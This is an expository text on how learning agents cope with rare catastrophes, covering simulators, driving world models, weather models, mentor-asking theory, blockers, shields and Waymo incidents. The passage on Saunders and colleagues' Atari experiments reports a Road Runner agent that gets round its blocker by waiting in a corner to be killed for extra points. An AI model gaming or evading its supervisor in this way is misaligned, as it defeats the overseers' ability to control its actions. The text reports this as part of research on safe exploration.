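Random sampling may miss the dangerous combinations, so Pan, Seita and colleagues trained a second agent to look for them (*Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). In a racing simulator, the two agents took turns controlling the same car. The first tried to drive well, while the second, the adversary, received more reward when the car did badly and favoured actions whose results were uncertain. The adversary joined only after the first agent had learned basic skills, because otherwise the first agent never received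 any reward. Agents trained this way crashed substantially less than agents trained without an adversary. But the adversary could use only the car's ordinary controls, so it could reveal crashes caused by bad driving but not those caused by, for example, a burst tyre.

Weather models can produce storms more extreme than any on record. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used a weather model that can calculate how each small change to the starting conditions affects the outcome. By adjusting those conditions slightly, they turned Fiona into a storm with a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's, which indicates a more intense storm. They produced similar storms from four other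 hurricanes.

Hakim and Agrawal chose the kind of outcome to search for, but nobody had to program such a storm. Their search shows that the model can produce the storm, but not how often to expect one. To estimate frequencies, researchers can run a model for many simulated years. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) uses 10,560 simulated years from a machine-learning climate model. An event with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 should occur about ten times in that many years. The study calls for more work on whether such models are accurate enough for this purpose.

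### Failing in many simulated worlds

Even when a simulator includes the right hazards, its settings may differ from reality. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with CARL, an agent that first trains in many versions of an environment where failure does no harm. The agent has no information about how the versions differ. An ensemble of networks learns to predict the results of actions and the chance of a catastrophe. The agent then enters a new version, where it plans cautiously and keeps updating its predictions.

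The table shows the hardest test in each of four simulated tasks, for a version of CARL that subtracts a penalty for the predicted chance of catastrophe.

| Task | Training range | Hardest test | Failures while adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a car round a corner | Car width 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.20 | Far fewer collisions than other methods, which collided in nearly every episode |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Pole length 0.4 to 0.8 | 2.5 | Failed in nearly every episode, like the other methods, but balanced the pole for longer |
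| Running | Various joints disabled | Front foot disabled | Fewest of any method |
| Rotating two balls in a robot hand | Ball size 0.026 to 0.027 | 0.029 | Fewer drops than the same kind of agent without caution |

The car was the only one to complete its turn at the greatest width. It drove more slowly and took a wider line round the corner.

Zhang and colleagues had to label the catastrophic states for this version. Another version needed no labels and instead maximised the average of the worst half of its predicted returns, a tail-weighted objective. It scored about 750 in the running task, compared with about 1,400 for the version with labels, and it dropped the balls more often than an agent with no caution. In these tasks, labelling the catastrophes helped more than giving extra weight to low returns.

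The pole task shows a limit of training on varied environments. Experience with shorter poles taught CARL to be careful, but not how to keep a pole three times as long upright. The variations were also limited to ones Zhang and colleagues had thought of.

### When the mechanism is missing

Suppose the delivery agent's simulator does not model ice. The agent can make ten million simulated trips without skidding on a frozen bend, and the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3 in ten million on the crash rate. This bound is correct for the simulator but does not account for ice on real roads. Making every simulated hazard a thousand times as frequent would still not expose the agent to ice.

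More training can even make the agent more dangerous. If the simulator makes fast cornering look safe, an agent seeking the highest return will learn to corner fast. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically.

### What a model learns from safe driving

A world model is a neural network that learns from data to predict what will follow an action, so programmers don't have to write every mechanism by hand. In driving, it typically starts from a camera image and a planned path and generates the next few seconds of video. A planner can then compare the predicted results of several paths before choosing one.

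*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests whether models trained on ordinary driving can predict crashes. For each of 100 dashcam scenes that ended in a collision, the researchers gave two existing models, Vista and GEM, an image from half a second before impact and the path the car took. Vista predicted a collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. In many of the other predictions, the car left its given path, or the other vehicle moved at the same speed so that the gap never closed, and sometimes the other vehicle vanished.

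The researchers then trained a new model on routine driving and 6,194 clips of real crashes, giving extra weight to the parts of the image that contained other road users. It predicted a collision in 86% of the same scenes. On 50 safe clips from the same collection as the crash videos, it wrongly predicted a collision 8% of the time, compared with 2% for the existing models. On 100 clips of routine driving, no model had a false-alarm rate above 1%.

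The new model also made better choices in recordings from a real van approaching a pedestrian dummy. After the dummy began to cross, the new model favoured braking at all 30 decision points, while Vista did so at 30% of them. Before the dummy moved, the new model braked unnecessarily at three of 30 points and Vista at none.

These results show that the new model can distinguish an imminent crash from an ordinary scene, but not that it can estimate a crash rate of 1 in 1,000. About half of its training samples came from the collection of accident videos, so accidents were far more common in its training data than on any road. Even a perfect score on 100 safe clips would be consistent with a false-collision rate of up to 3%.

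*StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) tries to find rare outcomes without generating huge numbers of videos. A video world model of this type starts from random noise, and different noise leads to a different future. StressDream adjusts the noise until a second network judges that the video matches a written description, such as "a collision occurs". It also keeps the noise similar to what the model used in training, so the video stays plausible. With this method, the world models predicted 94% of failures, up from 54%. A robot trained to favour actions that passed this test succeeded in 71% of attempts, compared with 39% without it.

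The method could not compensate for missing experience. When Seo and colleagues steered a version of Vista that had not trained on collisions, it still could not generate them convincingly. Its videos matched the description less well than random videos from a version that had trained on collisions. Vista's 9% in the dashcam test suggests that the probability of a collision isn't always zero, but steering, like the reweighting in CVaR, depends on the model already giving an outcome some probability.

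### What broader video adds

A company can train its world model on more than its own driving logs. Waymo (2026) built its model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system trained on a large and varied collection of videos, and adapted it to generate both camera images and laser-scanner readings. Waymo says this lets it explore situations its cars have never observed, such as a tornado, an elephant in the road and a flooded suburban street with floating furniture.

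Broader video therefore widens the model's support. But an engineer still has to think of most of these scenes, since the company describes generating them from written prompts, road layouts and driving inputs. The videos also do not provide realistic probabilities. People film tornadoes because they are unusual, so the number of tornado videos is a poor guide to how often a taxi will encounter a tornado.

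A realistic simulation of a hazard does not ensure that a vehicle will respond correctly. In April 2026, about two months after Waymo published its simulated flood, one of its cars, with no one on board, encountered a flooded road in San Antonio. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. The flood swept it away, The Washington Times (2026) reported, and nobody was hurt.

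Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and restricted driving at times and places with a high risk of floods on faster roads. The recall report gives no cause, so we can't tell from it whether the software had trained on simulated floods. But the car failed even though it had detected the water. An agent can learn from a simulated flood that it should stop only if the simulator models how moving water can carry a car away, as well as what a flooded street looks like.

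### Testing learned models on unseen extremes

Weather forecasting provides a more direct test, because researchers can remove storms from a model's training data and then check its forecasts against real ones. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of the FourCastNet model on weather from 1979 to 2015. One version was trained on all the data, and the others on data without tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the three strongest categories, either worldwide or in a single ocean region. The researchers then tested these versions on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

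All the versions were about equally accurate on global weather, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed that strong storms were missing from the training data. But the version trained without any strong storms could not accurately forecast the Category 5 cyclones. Versions missing only one region's strong storms did better, which suggests that a model can apply what it learns about strong storms in one ocean to another.

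Newer models perform well on many real extremes. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that probabilistic AI models, which forecast a range of outcomes, beat a leading physics-based system on record-breaking heat in every region they studied. The AI models missed fewer records and gave more accurate probabilities for extreme heat. Wessel and colleagues argue that many earlier reports of weakness came from comparing single forecasts instead of probabilities. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use outperformed the physics-based system by a larger margin near cyclones than worldwide.

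These successes are compatible with the failure that Sun and colleagues found. The newer tests did not remove all comparable events from the training data, and a temperature that breaks the record in one place may be common in another. A model may therefore predict a local record by combining what it learned from other places, yet still fail on a storm stronger than any in its data.

### Whether the simulated probabilities are right

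Forecasters can check their probabilities for extreme heat because many places have heatwaves every year. It is harder for the makers of a driving simulator to check its crash rate for a single road. If the simulator puts the shortcut's crash rate at 1 in 10,000, then by the rule of three they would need about 30,000 real trips without a crash to be 95% confident that the real rate is no higher.

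The makers can instead measure more common events and let the simulator combine them. Suppose a crash happens on the shortcut when the bend is wet and the driver ahead brakes hard, and each occurs on 1% of trips. A simulator that treats them as independent gives a crash probability of 1 in 10,000, so the shortcut's average return is 9.0 and a risk-neutral agent takes it. But if drivers brake hard on 10% of wet trips, the crash probability is 1 in 1,000 and the detour is better. The simulator has the right frequency for each hazard, but the agent will choose the right road only if the makers also knew that drivers brake hard more often in the wet.

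## What mentors, vetoes and written knowledge can supply

Someone who drives the shortcut every winter may already know that people brake harder in the wet. That driver could tell the simulator's makers, or tell the delivery agent directly to take the detour. Either way, a person's knowledge would help the agent avoid a danger it has never encountered. An agent can get this help by asking what to do, by having someone block its dangerous actions, or by drawing on what people have written.

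### An agent that can ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that faces $T$ situations in a row. In each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ of taking action $y_t$ in situation $x_t$ is the chance of getting through that round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the chance of getting through every round. The agent's regret is the gap between the mentor's chance and its own:

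$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t, m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, y_t),$$

where $m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$.

Most learning theory adds payoffs together and requires only that the average shortfall shrink to zero, which is too weak a standard for catastrophes. An agent that runs a 1% risk in each of 10,000 rounds has an average shortfall of only 0.01, but its chance of surviving them all is about 2 in 10^44. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows. They also require the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero, so that it eventually works on its own.

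The agent never observes a payoff. After a safe trip it knows that it didn't crash, but it doesn't know how likely a crash was. All its information comes from the mentor's answers, so it needs some reason to think that an answer in one situation applies to another. Plaut and colleagues assume that advice carries over to similar situations:

$$\big|\mu_t(x, m(x)) - \mu_t(x, m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

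Using the mentor's answer from situation $x'$ in situation $x$ adds a risk of at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably also holds for a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the distance between the two spots has to be defined as large.

### Small mistakes that add up

This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent's rate of asking the mentor for help falls to zero, then in the worst case its regret approaches 1, meaning the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would be certain to avoid.

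Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, which is greatest in the middle of the section and zero at its edges. Which action is safe varies from section to section without a pattern, so knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in another.

Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with $L$ = 1. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, so the agent has to guess there, and it guesses wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong guess adds a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average, but together the wrong guesses leave the agent about a 1 in 77,000 chance of survival.

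The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. If there were fewer sections, the agent could ask about each one, and if there were as many sections as rounds, each mistake would do so little harm that the agent would have a fair chance of surviving. When the agent asks at a falling rate, there is always a gap between the number of questions and the number of rounds. The result holds even if the agent knows $L$ and every future situation in advance.

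### Mentors whose rule can be learned

The construction works because the mentor's behaviour has no pattern. Real mentors usually follow simpler rules. If a mentor brakes whenever the speed is above some limit, then an answer at 50 km/h also helps at other speeds, because a mentor who doesn't brake at 50 won't brake at 40 either.

The VC dimension measures this kind of simplicity. It is the size of the largest group of situations in which the possible rules allow every combination of two actions. For speed limits it is 1, and for the 10,000 patternless sections it is 10,000. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can meet both requirements if it knows a class of rules that contains the mentor's, the class has a finite VC dimension, and the situations are not too concentrated in a few places. (If an adversary can pick each situation exactly, they need a stricter measure, the Littlestone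 dimension, to be finite.)

Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every candidate rule a weight, and in each round pick a rule at random in proportion to the weights.
2. Now and then, ask the mentor at random and lower the weight of every rule that disagrees with the answer.
3. Before acting, find the nearest earlier situation in which the mentor, when asked, chose the action the agent is about to take. If it is too far away, ask.

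The random questions keep the number of wrong actions low, and the distance check limits the risk that each one adds. With suitable settings, the number of wrong actions multiplied by the risk of each shrinks to zero as $T$ grows.

The distance check also avoids a fault of the novelty detectors, which treat the shortcut as familiar after the agent has made 500 safe trips. Those trips don't affect the distance check, because no mentor chose the shortcut on any of them. At the fork, the agent asks the mentor, who takes the detour. The agent takes the detour from then on, without knowing why the mentor chose it.

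But the guarantee is only as good as the mentor. If the mentor takes the shortcut too, the agent will copy it, and each of them will have a 63% chance of crashing over 1,000 trips, even though the agent has zero regret relative to the mentor. Plaut and colleagues recommend that high-stakes applications have a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that without one it may be better to avoid the application.

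### Mistakes that change what comes next

This model compares the agent and the mentor in the same situations, but a mistake can put the agent in a situation the mentor would never have reached. In 2025 Plaut and colleagues extended the result to environments where errors can be permanent and the agent must also earn rewards. They start the agent and the mentor in the same place, let each run separately, and compare their total rewards. In the Heaven or Hell problem, an agent that enters Hell while its mentor enters Heaven falls another point behind at every later step.

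The proof splits the agent's shortfall into two parts. The agent may have ended up in worse situations than the mentor, and it may act worse than the mentor would in the situations it is in. An agent that avoids catastrophe in the first model has to follow the mentor so closely that it rarely leaves the mentor's course, which keeps both parts small. The total reward shortfall is at most $T+1$ times the total added risk in the first model. Since that risk shrinks to zero, so does the average shortfall per step.

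Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also defers to a mentor, but it has to compute with a prior over whole world-models. This agent needs only distances between situations, though it has to ask many questions. The number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ when each situation has $n$ dimensions. The table ignores constant factors.

| Dimensions $n$ | Questions grow roughly as | Share of rounds with a question, over a million rounds | Rounds before the share falls to 1% |
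|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $T^{3/4}$ | 3% | 100 million |
| 2 | $T^{5/6}$ | 10% | 1 trillion |
| 3 | $T^{7/8}$ | 18% | 10^16 |
| 8 | $T^{17/18}$ | 46% | 10^36 |

Plaut and colleagues state that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It asks too many questions, and it needs to measure distances between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect novelty detector. They suggest starting the agent with a record of the mentor's past decisions, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space of situations by asking.

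The agent is also guaranteed only to do about as well as the mentor. If the mentor never tries the city's new bypass, the agent has no reason to try it either. Plaut and colleagues credit Vanessa Kosoy with a 2019 result in which the agent can outdo its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result assumes a finite number of states and of hypotheses about the world.

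### Blocking dangerous actions

An agent can ask for help only if it notices that it needs it, but a supervisor who watches every action can step in without being asked. In an early experiment, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (*Trial without Error*, 2017) tried this with agents learning to play Atari games. A person watched a slowed-down game for about four hours, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one, and penalized the agent for attempting it. A neural network called the blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over as supervisor.

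Atari games have no real catastrophes, so Saunders and colleagues treated one outcome in each game as a catastrophe. Without supervision, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in every game.

| Game | Outcome that counted as a catastrophe | Result with supervision |
|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | The paddle enters a zone near the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| *Space Invaders* | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
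| *Road Runner* | The agent dies on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

In *Road Runner*, dying at the right moment let the agent replay part of the first level and earn more points. An early version of the blocker prevented this until about 16 million frames into training, when the agent found a new method: waiting in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote, its pursuer, to kill it. The blocker failed to stop this because the corner looked unlike its training examples. An agent that keeps trying new things will in effect search for cases its supervisor misses, and here the extra points rewarded it for finding one.

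The agents also kept attempting actions that the blocker had stopped. Even after mastering *Pong*, an agent attempted a catastrophe in about one episode in 100. Between updates, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action ranged from one in a billion to 30%. The attempts stopped completely only when Saunders and colleagues turned off both learning and random choice, which points to the same forgetting that Lipton and colleagues described. Agents that were penalized but not blocked never stopped causing catastrophes. A designer therefore can't remove the blocker once the agent seems to have learned.

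### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the supervisor's working time as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N,$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs to judge one action, $\rho$ is the number of actions they watch for each catastrophic one, and $N$ is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs. In *Pong* these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to a little over four hours.

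The time was short because the untrained agent kept attempting catastrophes. Once it had learned to avoid them, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Saunders and colleagues estimated that it would take a year or more for *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player can fall off ledges in many different rooms. A supervisor has to watch longer to see rarer catastrophes, just as an agent takes longer to find rarer hazards by itself. If the delivery agent came close to a crash once in 1,000 trips and each trip took half an hour, a supervisor would need about 30 years of full-time work to collect 120 examples.

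Supervision at least doesn't require 120 crashes, but the supervisor has to see each one coming in time to block it. Saunders and colleagues tested only catastrophes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment. Other failures begin much earlier. In *Pong*, a player often makes the decisive error hundreds of frames before losing the point. If a delivery vehicle drives down a snowy hill too steep for it to climb again, the supervisor may see nothing alarming until it reaches the bottom, when blocking its actions can no longer help.

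### Accidents that happen to someone else

A fleet can also learn from its members' accidents. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes a shared table of every combination of situation and action that has ended in catastrophe. The table acts as a shield because no agent may repeat a combination listed in it. If a city has 200 such combinations and a company has 1,000 vehicles, the fleet has at most 200 accidents. Without sharing, each vehicle might have to discover all 200 through its own accidents.

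They tested the idea on a grid where some squares occasionally contained lava. An agent gained 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 1,000 for stepping into lava. Ten agents with a shared shield learned the best route about ten times as fast as ten agents with separate shields. An existing risk-averse method that controls CVaR had even fewer accidents, but only because its agents almost never moved. After a few large losses, they had learned to treat the whole grid as dangerous, while the shield ruled out only the actions that had caused accidents.

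The shield doesn't prevent the first accident of each kind. It also depends on three assumptions that Shperberg and colleagues call strong: the agent can recognise an exact situation when it recurs, the table fits in memory, and someone can identify which action caused the accident. Identifying the cause is harder when accidents happen partly by chance. The first crash on the shortcut would rightly close that road to the whole fleet, but a single crash on a road with a one-in-ten-million risk would close that road too.

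Waymo's experience with roadworks shows how much work it can take to turn an accident record into a useful rule. According to The Washington Times (2026), Waymo's driverless taxis in the Phoenix area drove past closure signs into motorway construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June. The software update began on 16 June, according to the recall report from NHTSA (2026).

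The first incident could have protected the rest of the fleet only if someone had worked out what went wrong and described it broadly enough to cover other ramps and another city. A table entry for one ramp in Phoenix would have been too narrow. The update was much broader. It improved how the cars recognise construction zones and made them slow down when they might be in one. Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo still announced another recall in November, over closed motorway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic by hand.

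### Hazards that people have written about

Chemists avoid certain chemicals that nobody has ever been exposed to. Saunders and colleagues use this example to suggest that an agent with a good model of the world might recognise a catastrophic action that nobody has tried. Much of what chemists know is written down, and language models have trained on a great deal of it. Some of these models also accept images, so a designer could give one a camera picture and ask what might go wrong.

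This could help most with hazards the agent has no concept of. The family that brought a charcoal grill indoors had never heard of carbon monoxide, but the warning is in many safety leaflets, and a language model can repeat it. It could also point out that a log with columns for duration and toll has no place to record a crash.

An agent that has a name for a hazard still lacks a probability for it. The students who read descriptions in Hertwig and colleagues' experiment got the exact odds, but no book gives the crash rate on the delivery agent's shortcut. A language model might estimate it at 1 in 1,000 based on text about similar roads, and the designer would then have to decide how much weight to give that estimate relative to the agent's own trips.

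Suppose the designer counts the estimate as 1,000 trips with one crash. Adding the 500 clean trips gives a crash probability of 1 in 1,500, which makes the shortcut worth 3.3, so the agent takes the detour. If the designer counts the estimate as only 100 trips with a tenth of a crash, the probability is 1 in 6,000, the shortcut is worth 8.3, and a risk-neutral agent takes it. An agent that uses CVaR at the 1% level would value the shortcut at −157 and take the detour.

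The designer also cannot get a hazard's probability by counting how often people mention it, because text over-represents unusual events, just as video over-represents tornadoes.

The agent also has to connect the words to what its sensors detect. "Do not drive into deep water" is useful only to a vehicle that can tell how deep the water is. Uber knew that people cross streets outside crosswalks, but its path-prediction software in Tempe did not account for this.

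### What nobody has written down

Written knowledge suffers less from survivorship bias than an agent's own log. People who die in an accident can't describe it, but witnesses and investigators often can. Theory extends the record to chemicals that nobody has touched and disasters that have never happened. The record still omits dangers that left no witness or trace and that nobody has worked out or imagined.

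For a delivery agent, the missing knowledge is more often local or recent. No library has a record of the leaking gutter above one bend in the shortcut. If a bridge on the bypass collapsed last night, a language model that finished training last year will report no problem there. It would give the same report if the bridge were sound, so the report is no evidence that the road is safe. A designer who treats "no known hazards" as a low probability of hazards repeats the error of reading zero crashes as zero risk.

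A person consulted in the moment can sometimes fill this gap, but can also make mistakes. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with no passengers encountered a school bus picking up children in Austin, Texas. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It prompted a remote helper to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The helper answered "No", and the car drove past without injuring anyone.

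The car had done everything a cautious agent should. It detected its own uncertainty, chose a safe default and asked for help. Its question was simple and concerned a hazard that Waymo already knew well, having recalled 3,067 vehicles the month before over the same kind of incident. In the model that Plaut and colleagues use, a wrong answer like this would do lasting damage, because the agent would take it as the mentor's rule and might apply it to the next bus that looked similar.

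One safeguard is for the car to reject bad advice. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven American companies about their remote helpers, and all of them claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous instructions. The office noted that the school bus case casts doubt on this claim. The safeguard is also limited because a car that could reliably recognize dangerous answers would seldom need to ask for help.

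### When every vehicle asks at once

Even a mentor who is never wrong can be too busy to answer. On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote helper to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) reported to California's transport regulator that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble.

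At about 5 pm requests rose well above their usual level, and the helpers fell behind. Some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Over the whole period its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself.

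Waymo's first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked well in smaller power cuts.

The delays also affected the people handling the emergency. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one wait lasted 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that Waymo apologised at a city hearing and attributed the slow answers to the same surge.

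This can happen quickly. Suppose a company has 1,000 vehicles and 20 helpers, and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the helpers can handle 40 questions a minute. On an ordinary day each vehicle asks one question every 100 minutes. That makes ten questions a minute across the fleet, so the helpers are idle most of the time.

In a power cut, each vehicle sends the helpers a question after every five minutes of driving. The helpers still answer only 40 a minute, so each vehicle gets an answer once every 25 minutes. It spends five of those minutes driving and 20 waiting, so about 800 of the 1,000 vehicles are stationary at any moment. Doubling the number of helpers would still leave 600 stationary. The company would need about 100 helpers to keep up, five times as many as it has.

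The theorems about asking don't cover this problem. They concern the total number of questions over the agent's whole life, which one bad evening barely changes. They also assume that the mentor answers at once, so waiting does no harm. In San Francisco the cars waited in the road, a default that is safe for one car at a quiet junction but works poorly for dozens in heavy traffic. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the stranded taxis were blocking others, so helpers may have to free the cars in a particular order.

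Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 helpers on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Whether that is enough depends on how often the vehicles request help, which none of the seven companies disclosed, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo told the city it can add helpers as demand rises, but supervisors doubted this.

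Waymo's other remedy was to tell the whole fleet about a power cut once, so that each car doesn't have to request help at every junction. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes its director of product management as saying that cars in an area with a power cut no longer need to contact a helper at dark traffic lights. The company also set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. This works for an event that Waymo has already experienced and labelled. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that a storm flooded streets in the city in November 2026, several Waymo cars got stuck, and the company paused its service there again.

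A language model could answer thousands of vehicles at once without a queue, but vehicles that rely on one model share its mistakes. Suppose 1,000 vehicles meet the same kind of flooded street, and any answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. If separate people answer and their errors are independent, about ten vehicles get bad advice on average, and the worst 1% of cases average about 20. If one model gives every vehicle the same answer, there is a 99% chance that all the advice is right and a 1% chance that all 1,000 vehicles drive into the water.
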